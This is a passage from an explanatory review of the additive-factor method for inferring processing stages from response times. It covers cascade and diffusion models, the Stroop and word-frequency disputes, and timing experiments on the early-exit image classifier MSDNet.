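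The three models search in different ways:

- The random sampler takes a noisy reading at a random location, updates the probability that the target is at each location, and stops when one of these probabilities passes a threshold.
- The guided sampler does the same but always takes its next reading at the most probable location.
- A small neural network looks at a randomly placed window of 90 by 90 pixels and checks many positions within it at once. If it detects the target, it looks again at the same place. It doesn't remember where it has already searched.

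For the samplers, the response time was the number of readings. For the network, it was the number of looks plus an answer-checking time that increased with image size.

Mean time increased roughly in proportion to the number of pixels for the people and for all three models. The slopes differed, but the differences were hard to interpret because a step in a model has no fixed length in seconds. A linear increase is also poor evidence for item-by-item search, because the network produced one while processing up to 8,100 pixels at a time, although part of its increase comes from the time added by checking.

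The researchers then compared the shapes of the response time distributions. They divided each response time by the number of pixels, pooled the results across image sizes, and stretched each model's time scale to match each person's. People had many short times and a long tail of slow ones. The network came closest to this shape, followed by the guided sampler and then the random sampler. The ranking was the same under two measures of fit.

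This is good evidence that distributions can separate models with similar means, but weaker evidence that people search as the network does. When the network selects a location as the target, the program compares it with the true location and resumes the search if it is wrong. The samplers' programs do not do this. The better fit could come from this difference or from the way the network uses memory. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues warn that different mechanisms may produce similar distributions. The experiment also varied only the size of the image, so it did not test additivity.

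### Latency and total computation

For a neural network, the time until the answer arrives, or latency, follows the critical path. Total computation is a sum over everything the network executes, whether we count arithmetic operations or measure energy. These two measures can give different contrasts. The following are for processes A and B from the first table, with a separate processor for each when they run in parallel:

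| Arrangement | Contrast for latency | Contrast for total processor time |
|---|---|---|
| In series | 0 | 0 |
| In parallel, both must finish | −30 | 0 |
| In parallel, one is enough, and the other runs to its end | 30 | 0 |
| In parallel, one is enough, and the other stops at once | 30 | 60 |

In the first three rows, the total processor times are 220, 270, 280 and 330 ms, because both processes do all their work whatever the arrangement. We should therefore expect additive effects on total computation from any two separate processes that run to completion, so these effects are not evidence that one process follows the other. But they are some evidence that the processes are separate, because they suggest that neither factor changes how much work the other process does.

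Looped language models are a simple example, because they can send some tokens through the same layers more times than others. Suppose one word in a prompt needs 2 passes, or 3 if it is misspelt, and another needs 2 passes, or 4 if it is rare. The total number of passes is 4, 5, 6 or 7, so the effects add. If the computer processes both words at once and continues only when both are finished, the latency is 2, 3, 4 or 4 passes, and the contrast is −1. The same problem arises with reasoning tokens if a system follows several lines of reasoning at once and reports only the total number of tokens. The effects on that total will add if each factor lengthens a different line, even though the lines run in parallel.

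Shared hardware can make latency behave like total computation. If two parallel processes compete for a fully occupied processor, their latencies can add, as in the time-sharing example. An experimenter can avoid this by using hardware with spare capacity, or by counting the steps in the longest chain of dependent operations instead of measuring seconds.

The units within a layer don't depend on each other's results, so a computer can calculate them all at once. A count of layers treats them as one step, and two processes may therefore share the same layers. Suppose that a network identifies an object's colour within 10 or 15 layers and its shape within 12 or 18, and that it can exit after any layer once it has both. It exits after 12, 15, 18 or 18 layers, which gives a contrast of 12 − 15 − 18 + 18 = −3. Total computation is not additive here either, because the network calculates every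 unit in a layer even if it has already identified the colour. If every layer takes the same number of operations, the total is proportional to the number of layers and shows the same kind of interaction.

Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. Suppose early layers clean up a degraded image and later layers recognise the object. A skip connection may carry the degraded image directly to the later layers, so the two processes are no longer separated by a point that every path must pass through. Recognition can begin before the cleaning is complete, and the degradation can slow recognition directly. The effects may still add, but the arrangement no longer guarantees it. The layers still run one at a time, so a diagram of them can look serial even when their processes overlap.

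## Networks without discrete stages that can mimic them

In a recurrent network, every layer usually updates on every cycle. Later layers start processing the earlier layers' results long before those results are final, so no process has to finish before another begins. Some of these networks still produce additive effects, at least under certain conditions, which makes additivity weaker evidence for stages. The best-studied examples are small networks that psychologists built to explain how people read words and name colours.

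### The cascade model

McClelland introduced the cascade model in *On the time relations of mental processes* (1979). It is a chain of processes that all run continuously, each passing on its partial results to the next. The activation a of each process changes according to

da/dt = k(I − a)

where I is the input from the previous process, multiplied by a connection strength, and k is the rate. Activation moves towards its input, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A process with a rate of 0.02 per millisecond has a time constant of 1/0.02 = 50 ms, which means that it closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap every 50 ms if its input stays the same.

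When a stimulus appears, the last process in the chain has the activation

a(t) = A[1 − Σ Kᵢ exp(−kᵢt)]

after time t. A is the final output, the activation that the last process would approach if it ran forever. The sum has one term for each process, and Kᵢ is the product of kⱼ/(kⱼ − kᵢ) over all the other processes j. (The formula requires the rates to differ.) The system responds when a(t) reaches a threshold θ. Since activation approaches its final value without ever reaching it, no process is ever complete, and there is no moment at which one ends and the next begins.

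A factor can change the rate of a process, its final output, or both. McClelland found that factors affecting the rates of two different processes should have additive effects on response time, while factors affecting the rate of the same process tend to interact. Sternberg derived the same rule for stages.

The equation shows why. By the time of the response, the exponential terms for the fast processes have usually shrunk to almost nothing, leaving only the term for the slowest process, whose rate is kₛ. The response time is then approximately

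T ≈ (1/kₛ)[Σ ln(kⱼ/(kⱼ − kₛ)) − ln(1 − θ/A)]

with one term in the sum for each process other than the slowest. A factor that slows one of the faster processes changes only that process's term, so two such factors have additive effects. The final output also has its own term. But the rate of the slowest process appears everywhere, so a factor that changes it can interact with any other. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, accordingly give the condition for additivity as slowing two different processes that are both faster than the rest.

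Take an invented cascade of three processes with time constants of 200, 40 and 50 ms and a threshold at 80 percent of the normal final output. It responds after 424 ms when neither factor is slow. The full equation gives these contrasts:

| First factor | Second factor | Effects alone | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second process, 40 to 80 ms | Third process, 50 to 100 ms | 53 and 70 ms | −2 ms |
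| Third process, 50 to 100 ms | Final output 5% lower | 70 and 47 ms | 2 ms |
| Slowest process, 200 to 300 ms | Final output 5% lower | 157 and 47 ms | 23 ms |
| Final output 5% lower | Final output another 5% lower | 47 and 47 ms | 19 ms |
| Third process 1.5 times slower | Third process 1.5 times slower again | 34 and 34 ms | 20 ms |

The first and last rows follow the usual rule, but the second and fourth can break it. In the fourth row, the two factors could weaken the connections into two different processes. Their effects would still interact, so an experimenter would wrongly infer a shared process. The effects interact because the final output depends on the product of all the connection strengths. In the second row, both factors could act on the third process, one on its rate and one on the strength of its input. Their effects would be almost additive, so the experimenter would wrongly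 infer two processes.

Whether two factors appear additive can also depend on the threshold. If a cascade has only two processes, and each factor raises the time constant of a different one from 100 to 200 ms, neither process is fast compared with the other. The contrast is 12 ms with the threshold at half the final output, −1 ms at 80 percent and −21 ms at 90 percent. Someone who tested only the 80 percent threshold would report nearly perfect additivity. With true stages, raising the final threshold would not create an interaction if one of the factors affected only an earlier stage that had already finished.

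Roberts and Sternberg worked out which combinations of statistics a cascade model could produce, and ruled it out for their human data because even the best-fitting version had too much variance. This is a good reason to prefer stages to a cascade for the people in those experiments, but a much weaker reason for a recurrent network, which may be a cascade by construction.

### Additivity when evidence accumulates

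Other models, including random walks and diffusion models, have a single process that accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Thomas's *Processing time predictions of current models of perception* (2006) concerns what such models predict for an additive-factor experiment. Two factors that both weaken the evidence usually interact, as they did in the RTNet example, but there are exceptions when the evidence is weak enough for errors to be common.

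In a simple diffusion model, the total starts at zero and drifts towards the threshold for the correct answer, while noise pushes it up and down. A second threshold, equally far away on the other side, triggers the wrong answer. Let x be the drift times the distance to a threshold, divided by the variance of the noise. If noise alone takes 500 ms on average to reach one of the thresholds, the mean decision time is 500 × tanh(x)/x ms. Here are the times when each of two factors lowers x by 0.5:

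| x with neither factor | Neither | One | Both | Contrast | Errors with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 241 ms | 302 ms | 381 ms | 18 ms | 12% |
| 1.5 | 302 ms | 381 ms | 462 ms | 2 ms | 27% |
| 1.0 | 381 ms | 462 ms | 500 ms | −43 ms | 50% |

As strong evidence weakens, responses slow at an increasing rate. But the mean response time can't rise above 500 ms, because noise alone would produce an answer by then, so the curve has to flatten out. The curve is nearly straight between these two regions, so the effects look additive there even though both factors act on the same quantity in the same process.

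Error rates can expose this mimicry. If the experimenter raises the threshold until errors are rare, the mean decision time is close to the distance to the threshold divided by the drift, so two factors that each lower the drift by a fixed amount always have a positive contrast. Accuracy is therefore worth checking even when the response times look perfectly additive. A factor that only delays the start of accumulation would be additive with either of these factors at any threshold, but in that case the network would have two real stages.

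### The Stroop dispute

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word while trying to ignore its meaning. They are slower when the word names a different colour (incongruent) than when it is unrelated to colour (neutral), and faster when it names the ink colour (congruent). Stafford, Ingram and Gurney (2011), in *Piéron's Law Holds During Stroop Conflict*, crossed congruence with the saturation of the ink, from pale to deep. Piéron's law describes how response times fall as a stimulus becomes more intense.

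Twenty people named colours at five levels of saturation with all three kinds of word. They were slower with paler colours, but the effects of the word were the same at every saturation. The standard errors of the 15 mean response times averaged about 5 ms, or 8 ms by a different calculation. Sternberg called the data beautiful and the additivity persuasive. He suggested two stages. The first would discriminate the colour and take longer for paler colours. The second would retrieve and pronounce the colour's name, and the word would slow it down or speed it up. Recognising the word would be a third process, perhaps running in parallel with the first stage.

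Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, argued that the same data did not require stages. They used a diffusion model and a network from Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990). The network has one pathway for the colour and another for the word, which meet at the response units. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) explain that words interfere with colour naming more than colours interfere with word reading because the word pathway has stronger connections. They add that the network would read every word if it had no way to select a task. "Task demand" units select the task by strengthening the relevant pathway.

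Both pathways send activation to the response units continuously, and a response mechanism turns this activation into a response time. One of the network's best-known results is that incongruent words slow responses more than congruent words speed them up. In an earlier paper (2004), Stafford and Gurney had shown that this result depends on the response mechanism. They also found that every response mechanism they examined produced something like Piéron's law. Some of the patterns in a network's response times may therefore come from its response mechanism and not from the processing that precedes it.

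Stafford described the 2011 simulations in *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), a post on the blog idiolect. Versions of the network with and without discrete stages could both produce the additive pattern, and both could also produce non-additive patterns without changing their architecture. Stafford concluded that inferring stages from additivity is a mistake.

Sternberg replied in 2013 that the single-stage network had not produced additive effects at all. The earlier discussion of factors with more than two levels gave one of the two sets of differences he took from the simulation. Both are below, in arbitrary units, with their sums:

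| Colour saturation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruent minus neutral | 1.77 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| Neutral minus congruent | 2.15 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Incongruent minus congruent | 3.92 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 2.51 |

The full difference between incongruent and congruent words, which should be constant, is almost twice as large at the lowest saturation as at the middle one. Stafford and Gurney did not fit the network to the human data, so these units have no exact equivalent in milliseconds. But if 1.00 corresponded to 50 ms, incongruent words would take 50 to almost 90 ms longer than congruent ones, depending on saturation. The human experiment was probably precise enough to detect a change this large, so these numbers seem to support Sternberg.

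He also objected to the assumption that the network's inputs were "locked" together, so that a paler colour weakened the input for the word as well as the input for the colour. Stafford and Gurney had concluded that the network could not produce the pattern they wanted without locked inputs, and they suggested that this binding of information may matter more for additivity than discrete stages do.

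A simple accumulator shows why tying the inputs helps. Let a strong colour add 10 units of evidence per step and a conflicting word subtract 4, with a threshold of 60 units. A pale colour has 40 percent less input:

| | Neutral word | Conflicting word | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colour | 6 steps | 10 steps | 4 steps |
| Pale colour, word input unchanged | 10 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps |
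| Pale colour, word input also 40% weaker | 10 steps | 16.7 steps | 6.7 steps |

With untied inputs, the word overwhelms a pale colour, and the extra time is five times as long. With tied inputs, the word weakens along with the colour, and the extra time grows much less. Even then, the effects multiply rather than add.

Sternberg thought tied inputs were implausible for people. How fast someone recognises a word probably depends mainly on the brightness contrast between the word and its background, which the experimenters kept constant. He also pointed to a second experiment by Stafford, Ingram and Gurney, in which people named the colour of a patch while a white word appeared somewhere else. The patch's saturation could hardly have affected how visible the word was, yet the results were similar to the first experiment's.

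This is a good argument about people, but it may not apply to an artificial network. Many ways of degrading an input affect everything in it. For example, blurring a photograph of a coloured word would weaken both the colour and the word, and a network might combine the two from its first layer onwards. As in the second experiment, an experimenter can put the two sources of information in separate parts of the input, so that degrading one does not affect the other.

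The same network can also produce a clear interaction when a different property of the colour changes. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) describes simulations by Laeng and colleagues in which opponent colours, such as blue and yellow, interfered with each other less than colours such as blue and red. Whether two colours are opponents depends on the word as well as the ink, so this is not a clean test of additivity. But it suggests that the outcome depends as much on the choice of factor as on the architecture.

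Sternberg also claimed more generally in his reply, as described earlier, that every known alternative to stages gets its additive effects from distinct processes, each with its own factor. The cascade model mostly supports this claim, since its factors usually produce additivity by slowing two different processes. The exception, shown in the earlier table, is when one factor changes the rate of a process and the other changes the strength of its input. Rate and strength can be changed separately, but they are properties of one process. So the claim is a good rule of thumb, but additive effects in a cascade don't always mean that the factors act on separate processes.

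### Print quality and word frequency

A similar dispute concerns how people recognise words. In a lexical decision task, people decide whether a string of letters is a word. They take longer when the print is degraded and when the word is rare, and since 1975 many experiments have found that these two effects add. Degraded print slowed people by more than 100 ms in some experiments, and by more than 200 ms in one. Additive effects are what we would expect if people cleaned up the letters before looking up the word.

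Plaut and Booth reported in 2000 that a network without stages produced the same pattern. *Constraints on Computational Models of Basic Processes in Reading* (Besner, Wartak and Robidoux, 2008) describes the network as having 18 units for spelling, 100 hidden units and 100 units for meaning. Activation flows forward continuously, and the meaning units also send activation back to the hidden units. Plaut and Booth trained the network on frequent words twice as often as on rare ones. They simulated degraded print by lowering the input to the spelling units from 0.90 to 0.82, and counted the cycles the network took to settle.

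Plaut and Booth explained the additivity by the shape of the function that turns a unit's input into its activation, an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle. The effects of two factors should add if the factors move a unit along the straight part and interact if they push it onto a bend. Borowsky and Besner objected that the same part of the curve should then never produce both patterns. When Plaut and Booth ran more simulations in 2006, they found both patterns in the same range and conceded that their explanation was only approximate. They could not fully explain why the effects added, even though they could inspect every connection in the network.

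The evidence for additivity was also weaker than it looked. In Plaut and Booth's 2006 results, averaged over the words that preceded the test word, weakening the input to 0.82 to simulate poorer print slowed frequent words by 0.030 cycles and rare words by 0.019. The difference of 0.011 cycles was not significant, but it was almost half as large as the average slowdown, so the nonsignificant result is poor evidence for additivity.

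Besner and colleagues reran the simulations and matched Plaut and Booth's settling times to within 0.002 cycles. Then they weakened the input further, to 0.70 and 0.65. They also tested the network without a preceding word, since most of the experiments with people have none:

| Input strength | Slowing, in cycles | Estimated equivalent in people | Interaction with a preceding word | Interaction without one |
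|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.025 | 3 to 7 ms | Not significant | Negative |
| 0.75 | 0.061 | 8 to 17 ms | Not significant | Negative |
| 0.70 | 0.154 | 21 to 44 ms | Positive | Not significant |
| 0.65 | 0.385 | 54 to 109 ms | Positive | Positive |

A negative interaction means that degraded print slowed frequent words more than rare ones, which Besner and colleagues say no study of skilled readers had found. Without a preceding word, the interaction went from negative to positive as the print got worse, and was non-significant only in between. The diffusion model above does something similar. A contrast that changes smoothly from negative to positive must pass through zero, so one additive result may reflect the strength of the manipulation more than the architecture.

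The estimates in milliseconds are uncertain. Plaut and Booth had put the slowing at 35 ms for an input of 0.82 and 90 ms for 0.75, far more than Besner and colleagues' figures. Besner and colleagues compared the network's settling times with adults' response times, and the results depended on which simulation they used. Some of their equations also implied a negative time for everything the network leaves out. When they ruled that out, the estimate for the strongest manipulation fell to just under 60 ms. Even so, the network became non-additive well within the range where people's response times remain additive.

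### Reading aloud with and without feedback

Besner and colleagues suspected that feedback between the hidden units and the meaning units prevented consistent additivity. Robidoux and Besner tested this idea in 2017 on a different model, the Dual Route Cascaded model of reading aloud. This model detects letter features, then letters, and then works out the pronunciation by two routes. One route looks up the whole word in separate stores of spellings and pronunciations, with activation flowing in both directions. The other converts letters to sounds by rule, roughly from left to right, and activation along it flows only forward.

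They gave the model 70 frequent and 68 rare words, and removed one word that it misread when the print was badly degraded. They ran every word with and without feedback on the whole-word route. They also degraded the print by weakening either the input to the feature detectors or the connections from features to letters. They set each of these to 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20 percent of its normal strength.

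Here are the results for weaker input to the feature detectors. The slowing is for frequent words, in cycles, and the interaction is the coefficient from Robidoux and Besner's statistical model, which is larger when degraded print slows rare words more than frequent ones:

| Strength of input | Slowing, with feedback | Interaction, with feedback | Slowing, no feedback | Interaction, no feedback |
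|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.01 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 2.57 | 0.03 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 4.99 | 0.25 | 5.49 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 10.49 | 0.71 | 12.09 | 0.69 |

Feedback made no significant difference to the interaction at any strength. The interaction was clear at 40 and 20 percent with or without feedback. Robidoux and Besner describe the effects at 60 and 80 percent as additive, although the interaction at 60 percent without feedback was just significant (p = 0.044).

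The effects of the weaker manipulations are only roughly additive. Without feedback, the interaction coefficient stays between about 4 and 7 percent of the slowing at every strength. It looks negligible at 80 percent mainly because the slowing there is only one cycle. An experimenter could therefore make effects look additive in this model just by using a weak factor, which is another reason to require a clear main effect and to set the bounds for an equivalence test in proportion to that effect.

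Weakening the connections from features to letters produced larger interactions. With feedback, the interaction coefficient rose from 0.27 at 80 percent strength, which was not quite significant, to 3.73 at 20 percent. Switching off feedback made the interaction significantly smaller only at 20 percent, and did not remove it. So feedback doesn't seem to be why this model fails to produce additive effects, though it may still matter in Plaut and Booth's network, which works quite differently.

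People present the model with a harder problem. O'Malley and Besner had asked people in 2008 to read these words aloud, either on their own or mixed with made-up words:

| | Slowing from degraded print, frequent words | Slowing from degraded print, rare words | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 106 ms | 121 ms | 15 ms |
| Words mixed with made-up words | 108 ms | 111 ms | 3 ms |

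The interaction between print quality and word frequency almost disappeared when made-up words were present, but degraded print slowed frequent words by about as much as it did when made-up words were absent. Degrading the print less could make the interaction disappear in the model, but it would also make the slowing much smaller, so it can't explain both results.

Ziegler, Perry and Zorzi tried another approach with a related model, following McClelland's condition and slowing two processes that were faster than the rest. According to Robidoux and Besner, this failed because the model then misread many irregularly spelled words, such as "pint", whereas people in O'Malley and Besner's experiment did not. A cascade that can satisfy the condition for additivity in theory may therefore be unable to do so while performing the task correctly.

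Robidoux and Besner think people switch between two ways of reading. When the list contains only real words, activation cascades. When it includes made-up words, at least one early process finishes before passing on its result, perhaps to stop people from misreading a degraded made-up word as a real one. This explains both rows of the table, but they did not build a model that makes the switch. Their argument rests partly on being unable to think of a change to the existing model that would work, and someone else might find one.

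If they are right, whether a system has stages can depend on the other inputs in the experiment. A network with fixed connections can't adapt between separate runs, but a language model that receives many test items in one prompt could process each item differently depending on the others. Giving the model one item per prompt avoids this.

### Testing the method on networks with known stages

An additive result is stronger evidence for stages the less often networks without stages produce one. Psychologists studying people have to argue about how often that happens from a handful of models. With artificial networks, an experimenter can measure it by building networks with and without stages and running the same experiment on both.

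For the number-comparison task described earlier, the experimenter could train 20 recurrent networks in which all the layers update on every cycle, and another 20 with two modules, the second switched off until the first has settled. All 40 would get the same inputs and the same equivalence test. If 18 of the networks with stages and 4 of those without pass the test, an additive result is 4.5 times as likely from a network with stages as from one without. If we initially thought that an unknown network was equally likely to have stages or not, an additive result should make us about 82 percent confident that it does.

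Even odds may be too generous to stages, however, if we know that all the layers of the unknown network update on every cycle. In such a network, partial results flow forward by default, and training would have to create something that holds them back. If we started from odds of four to one against stages, the same result would leave us only 53 percent confident that the network has them.

A stricter test would help more than a larger sample of the same inputs. The reading networks passed at some strengths of degraded print and failed at others, so the experimenter could require additivity at four strengths and three thresholds. If 16 of the networks with stages passed this test and only one without stages did, the ratio would rise to 16. If we started with odds of four to one against a network having stages, a pass would then make us 80 percent confident that it has them.

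These figures apply to the unknown network only to the extent that it resembles the 40 known ones. Plaut and Booth's network has 218 units, and a far larger network might produce false additivity more or less often. The comparison networks should be similar to the unknown network in size, training method and stopping rule. Some should have tied inputs, since these brought the Stroop network closest to additivity without giving it stages.

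## Timing an image classifier that can stop early

Taylor and colleagues used response times to study how an image classifier works. Engineers had built the classifier to save computing time, whereas psychologists had built the reading and colour-naming networks as theories of how people think. The study applies the psychologists' methods to a deep network more directly than any other, and one of its experiments even crosses two factors, but it still falls well short of identifying stages.

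### Reasons for testing a network from outside

Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, argue that we can't explain a deep network by looking inside it, the way an engineer can explain a car by looking under the bonnet. Reading all the connection strengths of some image classifiers would take more than 50 years, and the reader still wouldn't understand the network. Taylor and Taylor recommend running experiments instead, as psychologists have done with the human mind since Donders.

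Taylor and Taylor also think that existing methods for explaining networks leave too much to the viewer's interpretation. In one of their examples, a network is given a photograph of a puppy with a long paper receipt. A popular explanation program marks the parts of the picture that favour the label "toilet tissue". It marks the receipt, which makes sense, but also much of the puppy's head. Taylor and Taylor expect most people to accept the receipt as the explanation and ignore the head.

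They prefer to state a hypothesis in advance and then try to disprove it. One example they follow is a test of PilotNet, a steering network from the chip company Nvidia. Its developers had a method for marking the parts of a road image that seemed to control the steering. They shifted only the marked parts, only the rest, or the whole image. Shifting the marked parts changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest changed it very little.

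This is a good argument for running experiments, but a weaker one for studying the network only from outside. PilotNet's developers chose which pixels to shift by looking at its internal activity. Studying a network from outside makes most sense when its internal activity can't be examined, or as a check on what someone has found by examining it.

In *Artificial Cognition*, a set of slides about the project, Shekhar says that response times can be used only if they vary and have a meaningful connection to performance. An ordinary image classifier's response times don't vary, so the researchers chose a classifier with early exits.

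### MSDNet and its five exits

In MSDNet, the early-exit classifier described earlier, the confidence at each of the five exits is the highest probability the network assigns to any label. Taylor and colleagues tested a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among its five most probable labels for 87.8 percent of images at the first exit and 92.3 percent at the last, so the final 28 of its 38 layers added only 4.5 percentage points.

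Taylor and colleagues reasoned that later layers build complex features out of simpler ones. An image that the network can recognise only by its complex features should therefore exit later and have a longer response time.

MSDNet's design weakens the link between depth and complexity. In most image classifiers, early layers represent fine detail and only later layers represent the image as a whole. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* explains that early exits work badly in such networks because the coarse features they need come later. MSDNet computes both fine and coarse features from its first layer onwards. Each exit uses the coarse features from every layer before it, so the exit at layer 38 can use those from layer 1 directly. Shekhar acknowledges that depth and complexity don't correspond perfectly, because layers share features.

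These connections are an even bigger problem for finding stages. Like the skip connections discussed earlier, they carry early results past any point that could separate two processes, so the arrangement doesn't guarantee additive effects.

### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

The first experiment compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of common objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Popular image classifiers are up to 45 percent less accurate on ObjectNet. Taylor and colleagues used labels that occur in both collections, and images for which the last exit had the correct label among its top five. The mean response time was 27.40 ms for ImageNet and 39.77 ms for ObjectNet.

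The statistical test (t = 9.29, p < .001) seems to have used the mean time at each confidence threshold as one observation. These observations are far from independent, because neighbouring thresholds use the same images and give almost the same times. Still, with so many photographs, a difference of 45 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that the network takes longer over harder images, but it doesn't identify a stage. ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in viewpoint, rotation and background all at once, and MSDNet had trained only on ImageNet. Any of these differences could have delayed its answers. This makes the comparison weaker than Donders's subtractions, because Donders knew which operation he meant to add. The experiment also gives only one difference between two means, so we can't calculate an interaction contrast.

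The times are also averages over thresholds from 0 to 1, which makes them hard to interpret as durations. Suppose that the five exits take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 ms, and that the network's highest confidence so far is 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the first four exits. The image leaves at the first exit for half of all thresholds, at the second for another fifth, and at each of the others for a tenth. Its average time is

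0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 21 ms

The same answer comes from 50 − 10 × (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9). When the exits are evenly spaced in time, the average is the time of the last exit minus a multiple of the summed confidences. If an unusual background lowered all four confidences by 0.05, the average would rise to 23 ms, even though a network with a threshold of 0.4 would still answer at the first exit.

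So if two factors had additive effects on this average, that would mean their effects on confidence add, which isn't evidence that one process finishes before another starts.

### Objects that do not belong in a scene

The second experiment is much closer to Sternberg's method. It used SCEGRAM, a set of photographs that psychologists made to study "scene grammar", the usual patterns of what objects appear in a scene and where. People look longer at objects that break these patterns. *Scene Grammar in Human and Machine Recognition of Objects and Scenes* had already used the same photographs to study people's eye movements and recognition networks. Taylor and colleagues cite it as evidence that violations of scene grammar make networks less accurate.

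SCEGRAM has 62 indoor scenes, each in four versions. The object either fits the meaning of the scene or doesn't, and its placement is either normal or odd. One scene is a kitchen:

| | Normal placement | Odd placement |
|---|---|---|
| Object fits the scene | A pot in a pile of dishes | A pot stuck to the dishwasher door |
| Object does not fit | A clock in a pile of dishes | A clock stuck to the dishwasher door |

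The rest of the scene stays the same, so this is a two-by-two design with matched inputs. Taylor and colleagues predicted that objects whose meaning did not fit the scene would slow the network. They did not expect odd placement to slow it, because the network had been trained only to recognise objects.

They timed MSDNet on all 248 photographs at every threshold, then divided the thresholds into four windows by the average exit the network reached. An analysis of variance tested the effects of meaning, placement and window, and all their interactions. The window had a very large effect (F(3,183) = 222.59, p < .001), but this was inevitable because a higher threshold can never make the network stop sooner.

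Meaning also had a significant effect (F(1,61) = 4.87, p = .031), with slower responses when the object didn't fit the scene. Neither placement nor any interaction had a significant effect.

As a control, the researchers timed the network on matching photographs taken after someone had physically removed the object. If the photographs with misfitting objects had also differed in lighting or background, the difference in time should have remained, but it was not significant (F(1,61) = 0.36, p = .55). The control is sensible, although a significant effect in one set and a non-significant effect in the other don't show that the two effects differ. The effects were about 2.2 and 0.6 times their standard errors. If they had the same direction, were equally precise and were unrelated across scenes, the difference between them would be only 1.1 times its standard error.

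The control also can't rule out that clocks are harder for the network to recognise than pots, whatever the scene. Ruling that out requires showing each object both in a scene where it belongs and in one where it doesn't.

The missing interaction between meaning and placement is not evidence for two stages, because a factor with no effect is trivially additive with any other. A network that ignored placement would give this result however many stages it had.

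The experiment doesn't show that MSDNet ignores placement, either. If the effect of placement was measured as precisely as the effect of meaning, it could have been nine-tenths as large and still not have been statistically significant. The interaction is even less certain. If its standard error was twice that of the effect of meaning, as in the earlier calculation, its 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 1.8 times the effect of meaning on either side of the estimate, so the interaction could be very large.

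The effect of meaning did not differ significantly between windows, so Taylor and colleagues wrote that they could not say when MSDNet processes meaning. In recordings of electrical activity from people's scalps, however, objects that don't fit produce an early response and oddly placed objects produce a later one.

Taylor and Taylor's account of the same experiment goes further, concluding that the early exits could not have had access to the features needed to classify misfitting objects, and that response times therefore show how features relate to depth. The data don't support this, because a small loss of confidence at every exit, including the first, would produce the same average delay.

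### Retrained and converted networks

Taylor and colleagues repeated the scene experiment on a version of MSDNet trained with self-distillation, which makes the early exits considerably more accurate by training them to match the probabilities that later exits produce. Phuong and Lampert (2019) developed this method in *Distillation-Based Training for Multi-Exit Architectures*.

The effect of meaning disappeared in this version. Taylor and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the network performing well so early. If the first exit is already confident about most scenes, an object that doesn't fit the scene can rarely delay the answer. But the network might still process meaning as before. Response times in an early-exit network can therefore depend on how its exits were trained, so one trained network is a poor basis for claims about an architecture.

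A longer study, *Neural Response Time Analysis* (Taylor, Shekhar and Taylor, 2021), extended the method and found that different classes of object have characteristic response time profiles. The researchers interpret these profiles as information about the features that define each class. The finding involves only one factor, the identity of the object, so it doesn't test additivity. A class could also have short response times for reasons that have little to do with its features, such as more uniform training photographs.

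The researchers also applied the method to standard networks that they had converted to stop early. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual way to build an early-exit model, which is to attach extra classifiers to intermediate layers. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images, the early classifiers must first shrink the large grids of numbers that those layers produce.

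Converting networks to stop early makes many more of them available for timing, but the response time then depends on when an added classifier can extract a confident answer. A better classifier might extract it several layers sooner. This measure is close to prediction depth, the layer at which simple classifiers start to agree with the final answer, and shares its weakness as a measure of duration.

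### Later work on the same architecture

Other researchers have compared MSDNet with people, but they fixed the response time and measured accuracy. Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, trained five people to answer when they heard a beep, which came between 200 and 1,000 ms after a small, noisy photograph appeared. They compared the people's accuracy with that of a 15-layer MSDNet at each of its seven exits. Accuracy grew with time in a similar way for both once the network's images had far more noise than the people's. But the researchers aligned the two time scales by eye, and only one person saw images at several noise levels.

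*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by some of the same researchers, was less favourable to MSDNet. It tested 148 people and four types of network on 16 categories of object. People's accuracy rose gradually as they had more time. MSDNet's rose steeply at the first exit and then barely changed, and it was among the worst matches to the human curves. The best match was CNet, whose layers pass on partial results as in McClelland's cascade. These results don't show that people lack stages, because the experiments fixed the response time and so couldn't test whether factors have additive effects on it.

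Researchers can also train MSDNet to have human-like response times. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) assigned each image a target exit based on how long people took to respond to it, and penalised the network for missing that exit. A network trained this way would be a bad subject for the additive-factor method. If the human times were additive, its exits might be additive too because it had learned to copy those times, even if it didn't have the same stages.

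### Turning the scene experiment into an additive-factor test

The most important change would be to choose two factors that both slow the network. Visual noise and viewpoint are reasonable candidates if the experimenter suspects that one process extracts an object's shape and another matches that shape to a category. Taylor and colleagues planned to study viewpoint, rotation and background next. The experimenter would need to test the noise in a pilot, because Rafiei and colleagues found that only 36 of their 60 copies of MSDNet were slower on noisier images.

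Each photograph should contain one main object. In a cluttered kitchen, the network may label the dishes instead of the clock, and its response time then reveals little about how it recognised the clock. With one object, the experimenter can also tell whether the answer is right. The scene study gives no error rates, and the visible advantage for normal scenes was at thresholds of about 0.2 and 0.4, where the network may answer while still quite unsure.

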